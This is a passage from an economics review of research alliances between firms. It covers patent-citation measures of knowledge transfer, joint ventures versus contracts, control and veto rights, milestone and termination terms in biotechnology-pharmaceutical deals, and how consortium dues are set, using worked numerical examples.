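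The share of citations added by examiners varied mostly from firm to firm. It was highest for foreign applicants, and higher for firms that filed many patents and for patents in electronics, communications and computing. Alcácer and colleagues also found that a substantial number of firms obtained patents without listing any citations themselves. Counting only applicants' citations would make these firms appear to have learned from no one.

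These differences matter less if each firm's habits stay the same, because researchers compare a firm's citations before and after an alliance, but they matter more for comparisons between countries. If examiners supply most of a Japanese firm's citations, its citation rate may partly reflect how American examiners search for patents. This weakens the finding that Japanese firms were no better at learning, though it doesn't suggest that they were better.

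Frankort (2013), in *Open Innovation Norms and Knowledge Transfer in Interfirm Technology Alliances*, avoids citations altogether. Frankort counts each firm's patents in every technology class and measures how similar the two firms' patterns are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical proportions. The score is

overlap = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

where a₁ and b₁ are the two firms' patents in the first class, a₂ and b₂ those in the second, and so on.

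Suppose Alder obtains 4 patents on resins and 3 on curing in a year, while Birch obtains 5 on curing and none on resins. Their overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. If Birch later obtains 3 on resins and 4 on curing, while Alder's pattern stays the same, the overlap rises to 24/25, or 0.96.

Examiners can't inflate Frankort's measure by adding citations. But it gives each pair of firms a single score, so by itself it doesn't show which firm moved towards the other. The score can also rise without either firm learning from the other, if both followed the same market.

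Frankort used this measure on American information technology alliances from 1980 to 1999 and found that contractual alliances became better at transferring knowledge, relative to joint ventures, as alliances became more common in the industry. The change was concentrated in two-partner alliances and in software and microelectronics. Frankort attributes it to reputation: firms that need many partners worry more about their reputations, which makes a contract safer. Other industry changes over those two decades could also have contributed, but the result is a reason not to treat the advantage joint ventures had in the 1980s as permanent.

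### Strategic citations and unpatented know-how

Applicants also have their own reasons to add or omit citations. Mowery and colleagues expected citations to be fairly complete, because a full list reduces the risk that the patent office will declare a conflict with someone else's claim. Birch might therefore cite an Alder patent it learned nothing from. It might also omit one it copied, to avoid drawing attention to the copying.

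If a firm consistently cited too much or too little, the error would largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. But the firm's citing habits may change with the alliance. Once Birch has a licence to Alder's patents, it has less reason to hide that its work builds on them, so its citations could rise even if it learns no more than before. *Firm Strategic Behavior, Knowledge Flows, and Patent Citations* (2019) treats firms' patent strategies as a source of error in citation measures.

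Know-how that nobody patents is harder to correct for. When Alder's technician shows a Birch chemist how to warm the resin, no patent records the lesson. Mowery and colleagues accept that citations may miss unwritten knowledge, but they assume it tends to be passed on along with the knowledge that appears in patents.

*Lens or Prism?* tests patent citations against a survey of research laboratories about knowledge from public research. Citations capture written knowledge but seem to miss knowledge exchanged more privately or under contract. The survey didn't measure how much citations miss in alliances between companies, but alliances are private and usually contractual, so citations could well miss more there.

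### Were the partners already converging?

Firms tend to ally with firms they already cite, and their technologies may have been growing more alike before the alliance. If Birch's rate of citing Alder had been rising by half a percentage point a year for years before they allied, a researcher who compared the pair with two random companies would wrongly attribute the whole trend to the alliance.

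Frankort compares each pair of firms with itself over time, which controls for any lasting similarity between the partners. The study also adjusts for the possibility that firms choose a joint venture for reasons that affect how much they learn. Neither step fully accounts for a trend specific to one pair. Because every pair in the sample had an alliance, the adjustment addresses the choice between a joint venture and a contract more than the decision to ally.

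A better comparison would be two firms that were converging at the same speed but never allied, perhaps because negotiations failed for reasons unrelated to research. Even then, one firm might have learned from the other by hiring its engineers.

### Learning is not the same as contributing

A cross-citation rate measures how much a firm uses its partner's knowledge in its own inventions, so it mostly captures private benefits and less of what the partners achieve together. Mowery and colleagues used a 1985 directory to match subsidiaries' patents to their parent companies, so they probably missed patents that a joint company founded in 1986 took out in its own name.

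Suppose Alder sends its three weakest chemists to the joint laboratory, but Birch's staff study Alder's patents, which are public. Birch's citation rate rises, and Alder looks generous. Now suppose Alder sends its best chemists, who spend two years on a primer that turns out to be impossible to make. Neither firm patents anything from the project and the citation rates don't change, so Alder looks as if it held back.

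A one-sided change is just as hard to interpret. If Birch starts citing Alder but Alder doesn't start citing Birch, Birch may have concealed what it knew. Or Alder may not have wanted to learn about curing because it was content to let Birch do it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know whom each firm sent to the venture and what those people did there.

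## Does joint ownership guard against opportunism better than a contract?

Joint ownership helps most when partners can't settle in advance who will do what or how to divide the proceeds. Otherwise a contract is usually enough, and most firms that do research together choose one. A jointly owned company, or equity joint venture, costs more to set up and takes longer to make decisions.

### How a jointly owned company could help

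Opportunism means exploiting a gap in an agreement at a partner's expense. Suppose Birch pays Alder a fixed fee to help develop a primer for bridges. A year later, Alder's chemists notice that the primer's resin might also protect ships, a use the contract doesn't mention. Alder could earn $2 million by moving its chemists to ship paint, but the delay would cost the bridge project $6 million. Alder moves them because it has no stake in the bridge project.

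If each firm instead owned half of a company that owned the project, the move would cut the value of Alder's shares by $3 million, so Alder would leave its chemists where they were. A quarter of the shares wouldn't be enough, since Alder would then lose only $1.5 million. A contract that gave Alder half the royalties on the bridge primer would work just as well here, but shares would also give Alder part of any value that nobody thought to list in a contract.

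Shares don't solve the problem of hidden effort. A partner with half the shares gets only half of what its extra work earns, so Holmstrom's theorem applies to a joint company as much as to a contract. If joint ownership makes partners work harder, it must be because they can see more of each other's work or make more decisions together.

Sampson (2004), in *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances*, uses the terms of real agreements to show how joint ownership might guard against opportunism. When Ramtron and Fujitsu developed ferroelectric technology under a contract, each managed the work at its own site. A joint venture typically has a shared board, through which both partners learn more about the work and have a say in strategy. It can also have its own general manager, as a circuit-making venture between Parlex and Shanghai Radio Factory did. The venture paid this manager,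 who could settle everyday questions the agreement had left open.

A jointly owned company can also keep the people its partners send. In a disk-drive venture between Read-Rite and Sumitomo Metal Industries, Sumitomo's staff became employees of the venture. Sumitomo could recall an employee only if both the venture's president and that employee agreed. Such a rule makes it harder for a partner to withdraw its engineers once it has learned what it wanted, but doesn't stop it from sending weaker engineers. Contracts have the same weakness. ST Microelectronics and Benchmarq each promised at least five employees for a joint team, but a minimum number doesn't ensure that the employees are skilled.

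### What joint ownership costs

The partners have to set up a company, agree on its rules, pay for its administration and then make decisions together. In a venture between SICPA Industries and Flex Products, a joint committee had to approve work unanimously before either firm was obliged to do it. This rule let each firm stop the other from steering the venture towards its own interests, but it also let either firm block a promising experiment. Sampson argues that slow decisions and internal politics do particular harm in research, because they discourage unusual ideas.

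A joint venture is also harder to leave than a contract. Under a contract, a partner usually keeps its own equipment and staff. Assets it contributes to a joint venture can belong to the venture until the partners dissolve it, so they may have to negotiate over each piece of equipment.

A joint venture may also make it easier for knowledge to leak between partners, because engineers who share a building can learn things about the other firm that are unrelated to the project. Patent citations suggest that joint ventures transfer more knowledge than licences do, but the findings on how well joint ventures contain leakage are mixed.

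### When firms choose joint ownership

Two early studies found that firms turn to equity when an alliance is hard to describe and monitor. Gary Pisano's 1989 study of biotechnology grouped minority shareholdings with joint ventures. Oxley's *Appropriability Hazards and Governance in Strategic Alliances* (1997) sorted alliances into three forms, with joint ventures as the most tightly governed. Both found that alliances covering more than one type of activity, such as research and manufacturing, were more likely to involve equity. Oxley also found that alliances were more tightly governed when they covered more technologies or had more partners.

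Pisano argued that shared ownership brings the partners' interests closer together and obliges them to disclose more to each other. Pisano also argued that projects based on existing technology carry less risk, because the partners can say at the outset who owns what.

García-Canal, Valdés-Llaneza and Sánchez-Lorda (2008), in *Technological flows and choice of joint ventures in technology alliances*, develop this idea. They sorted 2,853 alliances that involved European Union firms and began between 1992 and 1999 by what happened to the partners' technology:

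| What the partners did | Alliances | Share that were joint ventures |
|---|---|---|
| One passed on existing technology, with no joint research | 720 | 19% |
| Both contributed existing technology, with no joint research | 450 | 71% |
| Joint research based on one partner's technology | 341 | 11% |
| Joint research that combined the partners' technologies | 548 | 26% |
| Joint research with no existing technology to build on | 794 | 37% |

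Joint ventures were most common where partners combined finished technologies. Corning and Saint-Gobain formed one in 1994 to make glass-ceramic cooktops, with Corning supplying the product technology and Saint-Gobain the manufacturing process. It is hard to say how much of the profit on a cooktop comes from each contribution, but if the partners own shares in the business, they can divide the profit without working that out.

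When research starts from an existing technology, partners can usually protect themselves with a contract, for example by agreeing to own any new patents jointly. If the research starts from nothing, though, they can't specify the work in advance, so one partner may steer it towards its own needs. But García-Canal and colleagues found that the difference between this kind of research and a simple transfer of technology shrank by more than half once they accounted for other features of the alliances, including licences, the number of partners and the strength of patent protection.

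Research alone seems to be a weak reason to form a joint venture. In *Joint Ventures versus Contractual Agreements*, Comino, Mariel and Sandonís (2007) studied 1,344 alliances worldwide and found that those doing research were more likely than others to use contracts, especially in high-tech industries. García-Canal and colleagues cite figures from John Hagedoorn showing that joint ventures fell from 90% of new research partnerships in 1970 to less than 10% in 1998.

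### Why rivals often prefer contracts

Comino and colleagues found that rivals tended to choose contracts over joint ventures. García-Canal and colleagues found the same tendency, though with weaker evidence. This is surprising if joint ventures protect against opportunism, because rivals have the most to fear from each other and so should be especially keen on them.

Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, suggest that even a joint venture may not make competitors feel safe enough to share much, so they do less together. For example, partners can work on different parts of a design and combine them at the end, or do the research jointly but make and sell the products separately.

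Oxley and Sampson tested this on 208 research alliances from 1996 involving electronics and telecommunications equipment firms. In 63% of them, the partners did only research. The partners were in the same industry in 15% of these research-only alliances, but in none of the 37 alliances that added marketing without manufacturing. Partners from the same country also tended to do less together. Alliances without an industry leader were more likely to cover several activities, perhaps because lagging firms have less to protect and hope to overtake the leaders together.

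Firms seem to protect themselves by either narrowing the project or forming a joint venture, at least when the project might include manufacturing. Oxley and Sampson found that partners with a joint venture were more willing to manufacture together, and that partners that manufactured together were more likely to form a joint venture. They found no such link for marketing, which competitors tended to avoid.

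Competition law could also explain why rivals limit their cooperation. Oxley and Sampson doubt this, partly because American law has treated research ventures leniently since 1984. They also expected worries about competition law to affect whether firms chose a joint venture more than the range of activities in the project. But in their simpler estimates, being in the same industry was more strongly associated with avoiding a joint venture than with narrowing the project, so competition law may account for part of the pattern.

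### What the wrong choice costs

Firms may choose the wrong form, so their choices don't show which one works better. Sampson tried to measure the harm from choosing the wrong form in 464 research alliances that began between 1991 and 1993 and involved telecommunications equipment firms. Of these, 399 were contracts and 65 were joint ventures.

Sampson estimated how likely each alliance was to be a joint venture, given features such as the number of partners, the range of activities and the quality of the courts in the partners' countries. Sampson treated a high probability as a sign that a contract would leave the partners exposed to opportunism. Sampson then counted each firm's patents over the next four years, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and estimated separately how contracts and joint ventures affected the total.

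Simply comparing the two groups could mislead. For example, if firms form joint ventures for their riskiest projects, those ventures may produce few patents because of the risk rather than the joint ownership. Sampson corrected for this self-selection with a standard method developed by the economist James Heckman. It uses the first estimate, of which form firms would choose, to calculate how their unobserved reasons for choosing might distort the second. The correction made a clear difference to the estimates for joint ventures but not to those for contracts.

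A typical firm that formed a joint venture when the risk of opportunism was low had a predicted patent score of 26, but would have scored 107 with a contract. The opposite mistake made very little difference. A typical firm that used a contract when the risk was high scored 109, and would have scored 113 with a joint venture. Choosing the right form in both cases would have raised the combined score by 62%, from 135 to 220. Sampson's introduction gives an average gain of 138%, which appears to come from averaging the percentage gains for low and high risk instead.

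Sampson suggests that bureaucracy may harm research more than opportunism does, or that firms protect themselves without a joint venture, for example by each taking a separate stage of the work. Joint ventures may also pursue longer projects whose patents come after the four years.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Sampson counted all of a firm's patents, not just those from the alliance, and the legal form of one alliance is unlikely to quadruple a company's total patent output. The method for identifying mistakes is also weak. The first estimate correctly predicted the form of 86% of the alliances, but guessing "contract" every time would have done as well, because only 14% were joint ventures. With so few joint ventures, few alliances can have counted as high-risk, which required a predicted probability of a joint venture above 60%. The results are a reason to doubt that joint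 ventures are the safe default, but they are weak evidence of how much a firm loses by choosing one.

Sampson also found that having more than two partners was associated with almost 80% fewer patents among joint ventures, but made no clear difference among contracts. Firms are nevertheless more likely to choose a joint venture when there are more than two partners. A shared board is attractive because the extra partners are harder to monitor, but each of them also has to agree before the board can act.

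### Who should have a veto

Joint ownership of a laboratory usually means that each partner can stop the other from using it. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore showed that no more than one party should have a veto over an asset. They assume that contracts have gaps, so the partners have to bargain again later, and that the partners then split the gains from staying together equally.

Suppose Alder can spend $3 million training its chemists to use the laboratory. The training would add $5 million to the joint project, or $3 million to what Alder could earn by using the laboratory alone. If both firms have a veto, neither can earn anything without the other's consent. Alder would get half of the $5 million, which doesn't cover the cost, so it doesn't train anyone.

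If Alder owns the laboratory outright, training brings it $3 million plus half of the remaining $2 million, or $4 million in total, so the training is worthwhile. Birch would get half of what its own training adds whether or not it has a veto. The veto therefore weakens Alder's incentive to train without strengthening Birch's.

Rosenkranz and Schmitz (1999) show in *Know-how disclosure and incomplete contracts* that giving both partners a veto can be best when they also have know-how to share. Suppose Birch has a file of test results. Once Alder's chemists are trained, the file would add $6 million to the joint project, but $8 million to what Alder could earn alone. It adds less to the joint project because, while the firms work together, Alder can learn much of what is in the file by asking Birch's chemists.

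If Alder owns the laboratory, sharing the file leaves Birch $1 million worse off, because it improves Alder's bargaining position by more than it adds to the project. Birch therefore keeps the file to itself. If Birch has a veto, Alder can't use the laboratory without Birch's consent, so Birch gets half of the $6 million and shares the file.

The file also raises the value that Alder's training adds to the joint project from $5 million to $9 million, so Alder's half now covers the training's $3 million cost. Two vetoes therefore produce both the training and the file, while sole ownership produces only the training.

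Joint ownership can also mean that each partner may use an invention without the other's permission, as with some jointly owned patents. In the model, this is the best arrangement if the partners have no know-how to share, but it can be the worst if they do, because each firm fears that whatever it reveals will help its partner manage without it. Ventures that rely on the European Commission's exemption may face a similar problem, because every member must have full access to the final results.

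The case for two vetoes depends on the generous assumptions that the partners always reach an agreement in the end, so a veto never causes a deadlock, and that their know-how is useful only with the shared asset. If Alder can use Birch's file in its own factory, a veto over the laboratory won't protect Birch.

Partners must also decide how to divide the profits. *Bargaining, Revenue Sharing and Control Rights Allocation* uses a model in which both partners' effort is hidden to offer an explanation for why two-party ventures often give profit shares and control to the same partner. A contract can more easily separate control from profit shares, and drug alliances often assign particular decisions to particular partners.

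Firms that worry about losing know-how can also cross-license instead of setting up a joint laboratory. Pastor and Sandonis (2002), in *Research joint ventures vs. cross licensing agreements*, compare the two when research is uncertain and partners have private information. They find that a joint venture gives partners better incentives, uses synergies and helps know-how spread. But partners may withhold know-how from the venture, which in some cases makes cross-licensing the better choice. Alder and Birch could then share the additives and the curing process under licence, though probably not the technician's unwritten trick with the resin.

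## How do biotechnology and drug companies contract for research they cannot fully specify?

Drug companies tie much of what they pay to results that both sides can check, such as a successful trial, and agree in advance who will make the decisions that the contract can't settle. In a typical alliance, a large pharmaceutical company pays a small biotechnology firm to do most of the research in the search for a drug. This division of roles lets them use contract remedies that two equal partners would struggle to copy.

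### The terms of a typical alliance

Lerner and Malmendier (2008), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, describe the usual division of labour. The biotechnology firm does most of the research, the two firms develop the drug together, and the pharmaceutical company does most of the marketing. The biotechnology firm usually owns the patents but must license them to the pharmaceutical company, which takes most of the profit and pays a royalty.

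Companies signed about 700 biotechnology alliances in 2005 and promised about $56 billion in payments before any drug reached the market. That total overstates what changed hands because it includes payments for successes that many projects never achieve.

Suppose Alder is a small biotechnology firm and Birch is the pharmaceutical company that pays for its research. Their contract might contain these terms:

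| Term | How it works | What it does about holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront payment | Birch pays on signing | Nothing, because Alder keeps it however the work goes |
| Research funding | Birch pays for an agreed number of scientists | Secures a number of people, but not their quality or effort |
| Milestone payment | Birch pays when the project reaches a stated stage | Rewards effort and good staff |
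| Royalty | Alder gets a share of sales | Rewards effort, and makes it less attractive to license a drug that Alder privately doubts |
| Joint steering committee | Managers from both firms review plans and results | Makes it harder to hide findings or neglect the project |
| Control rights | Each firm gets the final say on certain decisions | Limits a partner's ability to steer the work towards its own interests |
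| Termination terms | Birch can stop the project and may keep the results | Discourages Alder from using Birch's money for other work |

The firms may negotiate over control rights for a long time. In 1992, the biotechnology firm Repligen and the pharmaceutical company Eli Lilly agreed to develop an antibody against inflammation after heart attacks. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, report that most of the argument was over who would manage the clinical trials, the marketing and the manufacturing.

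Repligen had a great deal of control over developing the main drug, which it knew best, while Lilly could review any work on side projects and controlled the marketing. A firm can also accept worse financial terms in exchange for control. Repligen accepted a lower royalty, 5% of the sales price, to keep the manufacturing unless it ran into serious trouble with regulators. It would also supply the drug to Lilly for about 15% of the sales price, which it believed would more than cover the cost of making it.

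### How large a milestone has to be

Suppose a trial has a 20% chance of success if Alder makes an ordinary effort. Extra work would cost Alder $5 million and raise the chance to 30%. If Birch promises a milestone payment of M for a successful trial, the extra work raises Alder's expected income by 0.1 × M. Alder will do the extra work only if this increase is at least $5 million, so the milestone payment must be at least $50 million.

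If the same scientists could instead earn Alder $3 million on one of its own projects, the extra work would cost Alder $8 million in total, and the milestone payment would have to be at least $80 million. A firm with many promising projects therefore needs a larger milestone payment to do the extra work, even if its scientists are as hardworking as those at other firms.

A milestone payment also rewards luck. With the $50 million milestone, Birch pays $15 million on average for $5 million of extra work, because Alder would have had a 20% chance of collecting the money without doing that work. Birch could offset this by cutting the upfront payment by $10 million, but not if Alder needs that money to keep its laboratory open.

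If Birch can't recover the $10 million, it may prefer not to offer the milestone. Let V be what a successful trial is worth to Birch. Offering the milestone pays off for Birch only if 0.3 × (V − 50) is at least 0.2 × V, that is, if V is at least $150 million. For the two firms together, the extra work is worthwhile whenever V is above $50 million. If V is between $50 million and $150 million, the firms therefore forgo extra work that would have been worth more than it cost.

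Royalties have a similar weakness. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005), in *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*, note that the firm that discovered the drug typically gets only about 10% of sales in early-stage deals. A 10% royalty would motivate Alder as much as the $50 million milestone does only if a successful trial brought expected sales of $500 million.

The choice of milestone matters as well as the size of the payment. If Birch pays when a trial starts, Alder gains by starting one with a drug it privately doubts. Paying only for good trial results removes that temptation, but Alder may have to wait years for the money.

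### Who should own the result

Milestones are hard to write into a contract when nobody knows what the research will produce. In *The Management of Innovation*, Aghion and Tirole (1994) asked who should own an invention that the partners can't describe in advance. In their model, the chance of success depends on a research unit's effort and a customer's investment (Aghion 2016, *Incitations à innover*, lecture slides).

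If the customer owns the invention, it doesn't have to pay the research unit once the invention is made, so the researchers make no effort. If the research unit owns it, the two sides have to bargain and each gets half the value, so both have some reason to contribute.

Suppose an invention would be worth $100 million and has a 30% chance of success without any special effort. Alder could raise the chance to 50% by spending $8 million. If Birch owns the invention, Alder does nothing extra, and Birch expects $30 million. If Alder owns it, the extra effort earns Alder another $10 million on average, which is more than the $8 million cost, so Alder makes the effort. Each firm then expects $25 million, and Alder has $17 million left after paying for its effort. Together they expect $42 million instead of $30 million.

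Alder should own the invention in this case because the project would be worth more, but Birch would then be $5 million worse off. If Alder paid Birch $10 million for ownership, both would gain. But if Alder is a small firm with no cash, it can't make that payment, so Birch keeps ownership and the project is worth less.

The answer changes if the customer's contribution matters more. Suppose Alder has little to add, but Birch could spend $15 million on better trials and raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Birch will spend the money if it keeps the whole $20 million gain, but not if it has to give half to Alder. Aghion uses this argument to explain why universities and independent laboratories do most basic research, while companies do more of their applied research in-house.

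Independent ownership has a further drawback. If an invention is likely to lead to another, a research firm that owns it may hide the details from its customer, for fear that the customer will compete for the next one.

*Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach* (Schmitz, 2019) complicates the case for letting researchers own their work. Its model adds hidden effort after the early results are in. Birch then has to offer Alder a share of any success, even if Birch owns everything, because otherwise Alder would not finish the job. That share is worth more when the early research has gone well, so Alder has a reason to do the early research properly even without owning the results.

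For example, suppose a promising early result could lead to a product worth $80 million and a weak one to a product worth $40 million. If Birch owns the project and sets the terms, its best offer to Alder is half the product's value. With the effort costs in Schmitz's model, Alder expects to net $8 million after a promising result and $2 million after a weak one.

If Alder owned the project but could earn only $40 million from the product without Birch, whatever the early result, Birch would offer just enough to match that. Alder would net $8 million either way, so ownership would protect it but leave it with less reason to do good early research.

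*The Management of Innovation* (2017), which shares its title with Aghion and Tirole's paper, tested their theory in an experiment with 576 people. As the theory predicts, ownership affected how participants split the revenue and how much they invested. But when participants could communicate, customers were less likely to block giving ownership to a research unit that had no cash. Company negotiators also talk to each other, so the theory may overstate this problem, though negotiators have more at stake than people in a laboratory.

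### When the researchers need the money

Real contracts rarely give one side all the control. Lerner and Merges checked which of 25 control rights went to the funder in each of 200 biotechnology alliances. Research firms with more revenue and financial resources gave up fewer rights, as Aghion and Tirole would expect.

The 1978 negotiations between ALZA, a drug-delivery firm, and the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy show why cash matters. ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it received. Ciba-Geigy got eight of ALZA's eleven board seats, a controlling majority on the committee that approved research, and the right to block ALZA's other alliances.

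ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, feared that a partner would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic was nearly out of money. It sold shares to the public in May 1991 and announced an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow that December. ImmuLogic kept many control rights, including an equal role in planning US marketing.

The timing of control is harder to explain. Aghion and Tirole's argument suggests that researchers should have more control early on, when their effort matters most and is hardest to describe in a contract. Lerner and Merges found that funders instead tended to get more rights in early-stage projects, although the pattern was less clear in their fuller analyses. Funders may get more rights in these projects because the firms doing the research are poorer. Aghion also suggests that drug research needs so much money from the start that the researchers' lack of cash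 outweighs everything else.

*Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) compares alliances signed when money from investors was plentiful with those signed when it was scarce. Small biotechnology firms seemed more likely to turn to large partners when they could raise less money from the public. In an earlier version covering 200 agreements from 1980 to 1995, Lerner and Tsai (2000) found that alliances did significantly worse if the firms signed them when money was scarce and gave most of the control to the large partner. The partners were also especially likely to renegotiate these agreements if the market improved.

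The renegotiations suggest that the small firms had accepted the terms because they had little choice. It is less certain that the allocation of control caused the poor results, because firms that had to sign in a bad year may also have had weaker drugs or less money to recover from a setback.

Even extensive control can't make researchers do what a funder wants. ALZA's scientists often worked around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions. Ciba-Geigy gave up in 1981 and agreed to sell its shares back to ALZA.

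### When scientists work on something else

Scientists can work hard on research that does nothing for the partner paying for it. Executives told Lerner and Malmendier that a major worry was that a research firm might spend one partner's money on its own drugs, on another partner's project or on questions that mainly interest academics. In 1993, for example, the biotechnology firm Alkermes sued its partner Cortex Pharmaceuticals, alleging that Cortex's research on a drug for a brain condition violated Alkermes's exclusive rights.

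Lerner and Malmendier looked for signs that research firms had the opportunity and inclination to divert effort. On average, the firms in their sample had signed 6.4 other research agreements in the previous three years, 4.8 of them involving similar technology. In a sample of 100 contracts, the research firms' patents cited an average of about 27 academic articles and other non-patent sources, compared with 14 for the funders' patents. These figures make the executives' worry plausible, though they don't show that anyone diverted effort.

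If the partners already have a specific compound in mind, the contract can list the experiments to run on it. Lerner and Malmendier show that a right to terminate can replace that list when the partners don't have a compound in mind. The funder can end the project for any reason, and if it does, it gets the rights to everything the researchers found, including discoveries outside the original project.

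Suppose Alder can concentrate on Birch's drug, making the drug worth $60 million to Birch and Alder's side discoveries worth $10 million to Alder. If Alder follows its own interests instead, the drug and the side discoveries are each worth $30 million. Under an ordinary contract that lets Alder keep its side discoveries, Alder will follow its own interests.

If Birch now has the right to terminate the project and take everything, it can get half of the drug's value without Alder's help, and a fifth of the value of the side discoveries. Birch also has to pay Alder $10 million if the project continues.

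If Alder has concentrated on the drug, Birch gets $50 million by continuing and $32 million by stopping, so it continues. If Alder has followed its own interests, Birch gets $20 million by continuing and $21 million by stopping, so it stops. Alder therefore gets $20 million if it concentrates on the drug and nothing if it follows its own interests.

Each part of the contract is necessary here. If Alder could keep its side discoveries after a termination, it would still get at least $30 million by following its own interests. Without the $10 million payment, Birch would rather continue a neglected project than stop it, and Alder would know this. If Birch could finish the drug almost as well without Alder, it might stop even after Alder had done good work, so the contract would need a termination fee to protect Alder.

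The method depends on Birch being able to see what Alder's scientists have been doing, even if Birch couldn't prove it to a judge. The method is less effective against a scientist who works on the right project but puts little thought into it.

Lerner and Malmendier then examined 580 contracts signed between 1980 and 2001. Almost all contained some right to terminate, and 39% let the funder terminate without showing that a specific event had occurred. Only 11% combined this with broad rights to the research. The combination appeared in 15% of contracts that named no specific compound and 9% of the others. After adjusting for other differences, they found that leaving the compound unspecified roughly doubled the odds of the combination.

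Termination rights alone weren't more common when the compound was unspecified, as they should have been if funders wanted them for other reasons, such as dropping researchers who turned out to be poor. A funder would also have little use for the wider discoveries of poor researchers.

Bargaining power is harder to rule out as an explanation, since a firm without a specific drug to offer may have to accept harsh terms. But the pattern was strongest among research firms that prestigious investment banks had taken public, and these firms probably had more bargaining power than most.

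The clause is uncommon even in contracts with no specific compound. About 85% of them lacked it, so most funders trusted their partners, relied on other terms or couldn't get their partners to agree. The sample also leans towards research firms successful enough to sell shares to the public. The study shows when firms use the clause, but it doesn't measure whether their scientists then spend more time on the right project.

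### Do partnered drugs do worse?

In 1997, Gary Pisano found that drugs developed by partners were less likely to advance through trials than drugs that firms developed alone. Researchers may neglect their partners' projects. Adverse selection could also explain the difference, because a biotechnology firm that knows which of its drugs are weak could license those and keep the best.

Danzon and colleagues found the opposite with a larger, more recent dataset covering over 900 firms between 1988 and 2000. They counted each disease for which a company tested a drug as a separate project. Having a partner made no clear difference in phase 1 trials, which test safety in healthy people. It was associated with a success rate 9 percentage points higher in phase 2, which tests whether a drug works in a small group of patients, and 14 points higher in phase 3, which tests it in a large group. Average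 success rates were about 73% in phase 2 and 61% in phase 3.

Experience probably explains part of the advantage. A firm that had worked on one phase 3 drug before had a predicted success rate of 51%, compared with 81% for a firm that had worked on thirty. Late trials are large and complicated, so a small firm can gain a lot from a partner that has run many of them. In phase 2, medium-sized firms did better than average when they had a large partner, but not when they had a small one.

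The one sign of trouble was that when small firms licensed drugs to medium-sized ones, the success rate in phase 1 was 9 percentage points below average. The small firms may have licensed out their weaker drugs or put less work into them. Large partners didn't have this problem, perhaps because they were better at judging drugs and managing the people who discovered them.

The two studies differ in age, size and probably mix of partners, any of which could explain their conflicting results. Neither result directly measures effort. A partnership can bring money and experience that more than make up for some slacking, so a high success rate doesn't prove that everyone worked hard.

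Large companies may also choose the most promising drugs. Danzon and colleagues included alliances that began at any time before a trial phase ended, so some partners may have joined after seeing encouraging results. The researchers counted every discontinued project as a failure, whatever the reason. Lilly, for instance, dropped its project with Repligen in 1995, citing a change in its own priorities, although the drug had reached human trials within thirteen months.

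A good drug can also do poorly because one of the firms behaves badly after signing. Ilan Guedj studied such opportunism in 2006. To separate its effect from that of choosing weak drugs, researchers would need to compare drugs that looked equally promising when the firms signed. Danzon and colleagues also lacked detailed data on contract terms, so they couldn't tell whether milestones or termination rights made a difference.

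### When neither side is simply the funder

Equal partners can divide control as Repligen and Lilly did, with each firm deciding the matters it knows best. They may find this easier, since firms with plenty of cash can pay each other for control instead of leaving it with whichever firm started in the stronger position.

Milestones are harder to copy. They work well if each partner has a separate task with a result that everyone can check. On a shared task, a payment from one partner to the other weakens the payer's reason to work, which is Holmstrom's budget-balance problem. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, are both doing the research, and a successful drug would be worth $100 million to each. If Birch owes Alder $50 million on success, Alder gains more from working hard, but Birch gains only half as much as before.

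Termination rights raise a similar difficulty. If either partner can stop the project and take everything, each has a reason to accuse the other of neglecting it. A partner with enough cash can instead promise to pay the other if the project ends. In the earlier example, Alder could agree to pay Birch $10 million on termination, instead of Birch paying Alder $10 million to continue. Birch would still stop a neglected project and continue a good one, but the payment would give it no reason to do its own share of the research.

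Funders can also withhold effort. Niedermayer and Wu describe large pharmaceutical companies that agree to work with small research firms and then cooperate very little, even though the large companies stand to gain more from a success. In 150 of the 580 contracts that Lerner and Malmendier studied, the funder clearly took part in the research as well as paying for it. Their results held up when these contracts were excluded, so the evidence for termination rights comes largely from alliances where one side mainly pays.

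Rivals may also have a reason to want the joint project to fail. Airbus and Boeing agreed in 1993 to research a very large passenger aircraft together, but stopped in 1995. Airbus then developed the A380 alone, and one of its employees suspected that Boeing had never wanted a new aircraft to compete with its 747. If so, a milestone payment would have motivated Boeing only if it was worth more than the 747 sales Boeing expected to lose.

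## How are contributions of money, staff and equipment counted?

Most ventures value a contribution at its cost to the member, because an auditor can check that cost against invoices or payroll. This works well for cash but badly for researchers, since a firm's best chemist may be worth several times as much as an average one but earn only a little more.

A consortium with one shared laboratory can rarely pay for results as drug companies do, so its members agree on what each must contribute.

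### Equal dues and dues based on sales

Equal dues are simple, but they drive away the firms that expect to gain least. Suppose a laboratory costs $10 million and would be worth $6 million to Alder, $4 million to Birch, $3 million to Cedar and $1.5 million to Elm. Each would owe $2.5 million, so Elm stays out. The other three would then owe $3.3 million each, so Cedar stays out too. Birch won't pay $5 million, and Alder won't pay the full $10 million alone, so the laboratory isn't built, even though it would have been worth $14.5 million to the four firms together.

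If each firm's gains are proportional to its sales, dues based on sales solve this. Every firm would pay about 69 cents for each dollar it gains, and all four would join.

SEMATECH used a version of this rule. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that each member owed 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million:

| Annual chip sales | Dues | Share of sales |
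|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5% |

The maximum fee gives very large firms a reason to stay, since a company with $3 billion in sales would otherwise owe $30 million and might prefer to do the research alone. The minimum fee stops a tiny firm from buying everyone's results for a few thousand dollars, but it also keeps out some firms that would have contributed. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small companies said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year.

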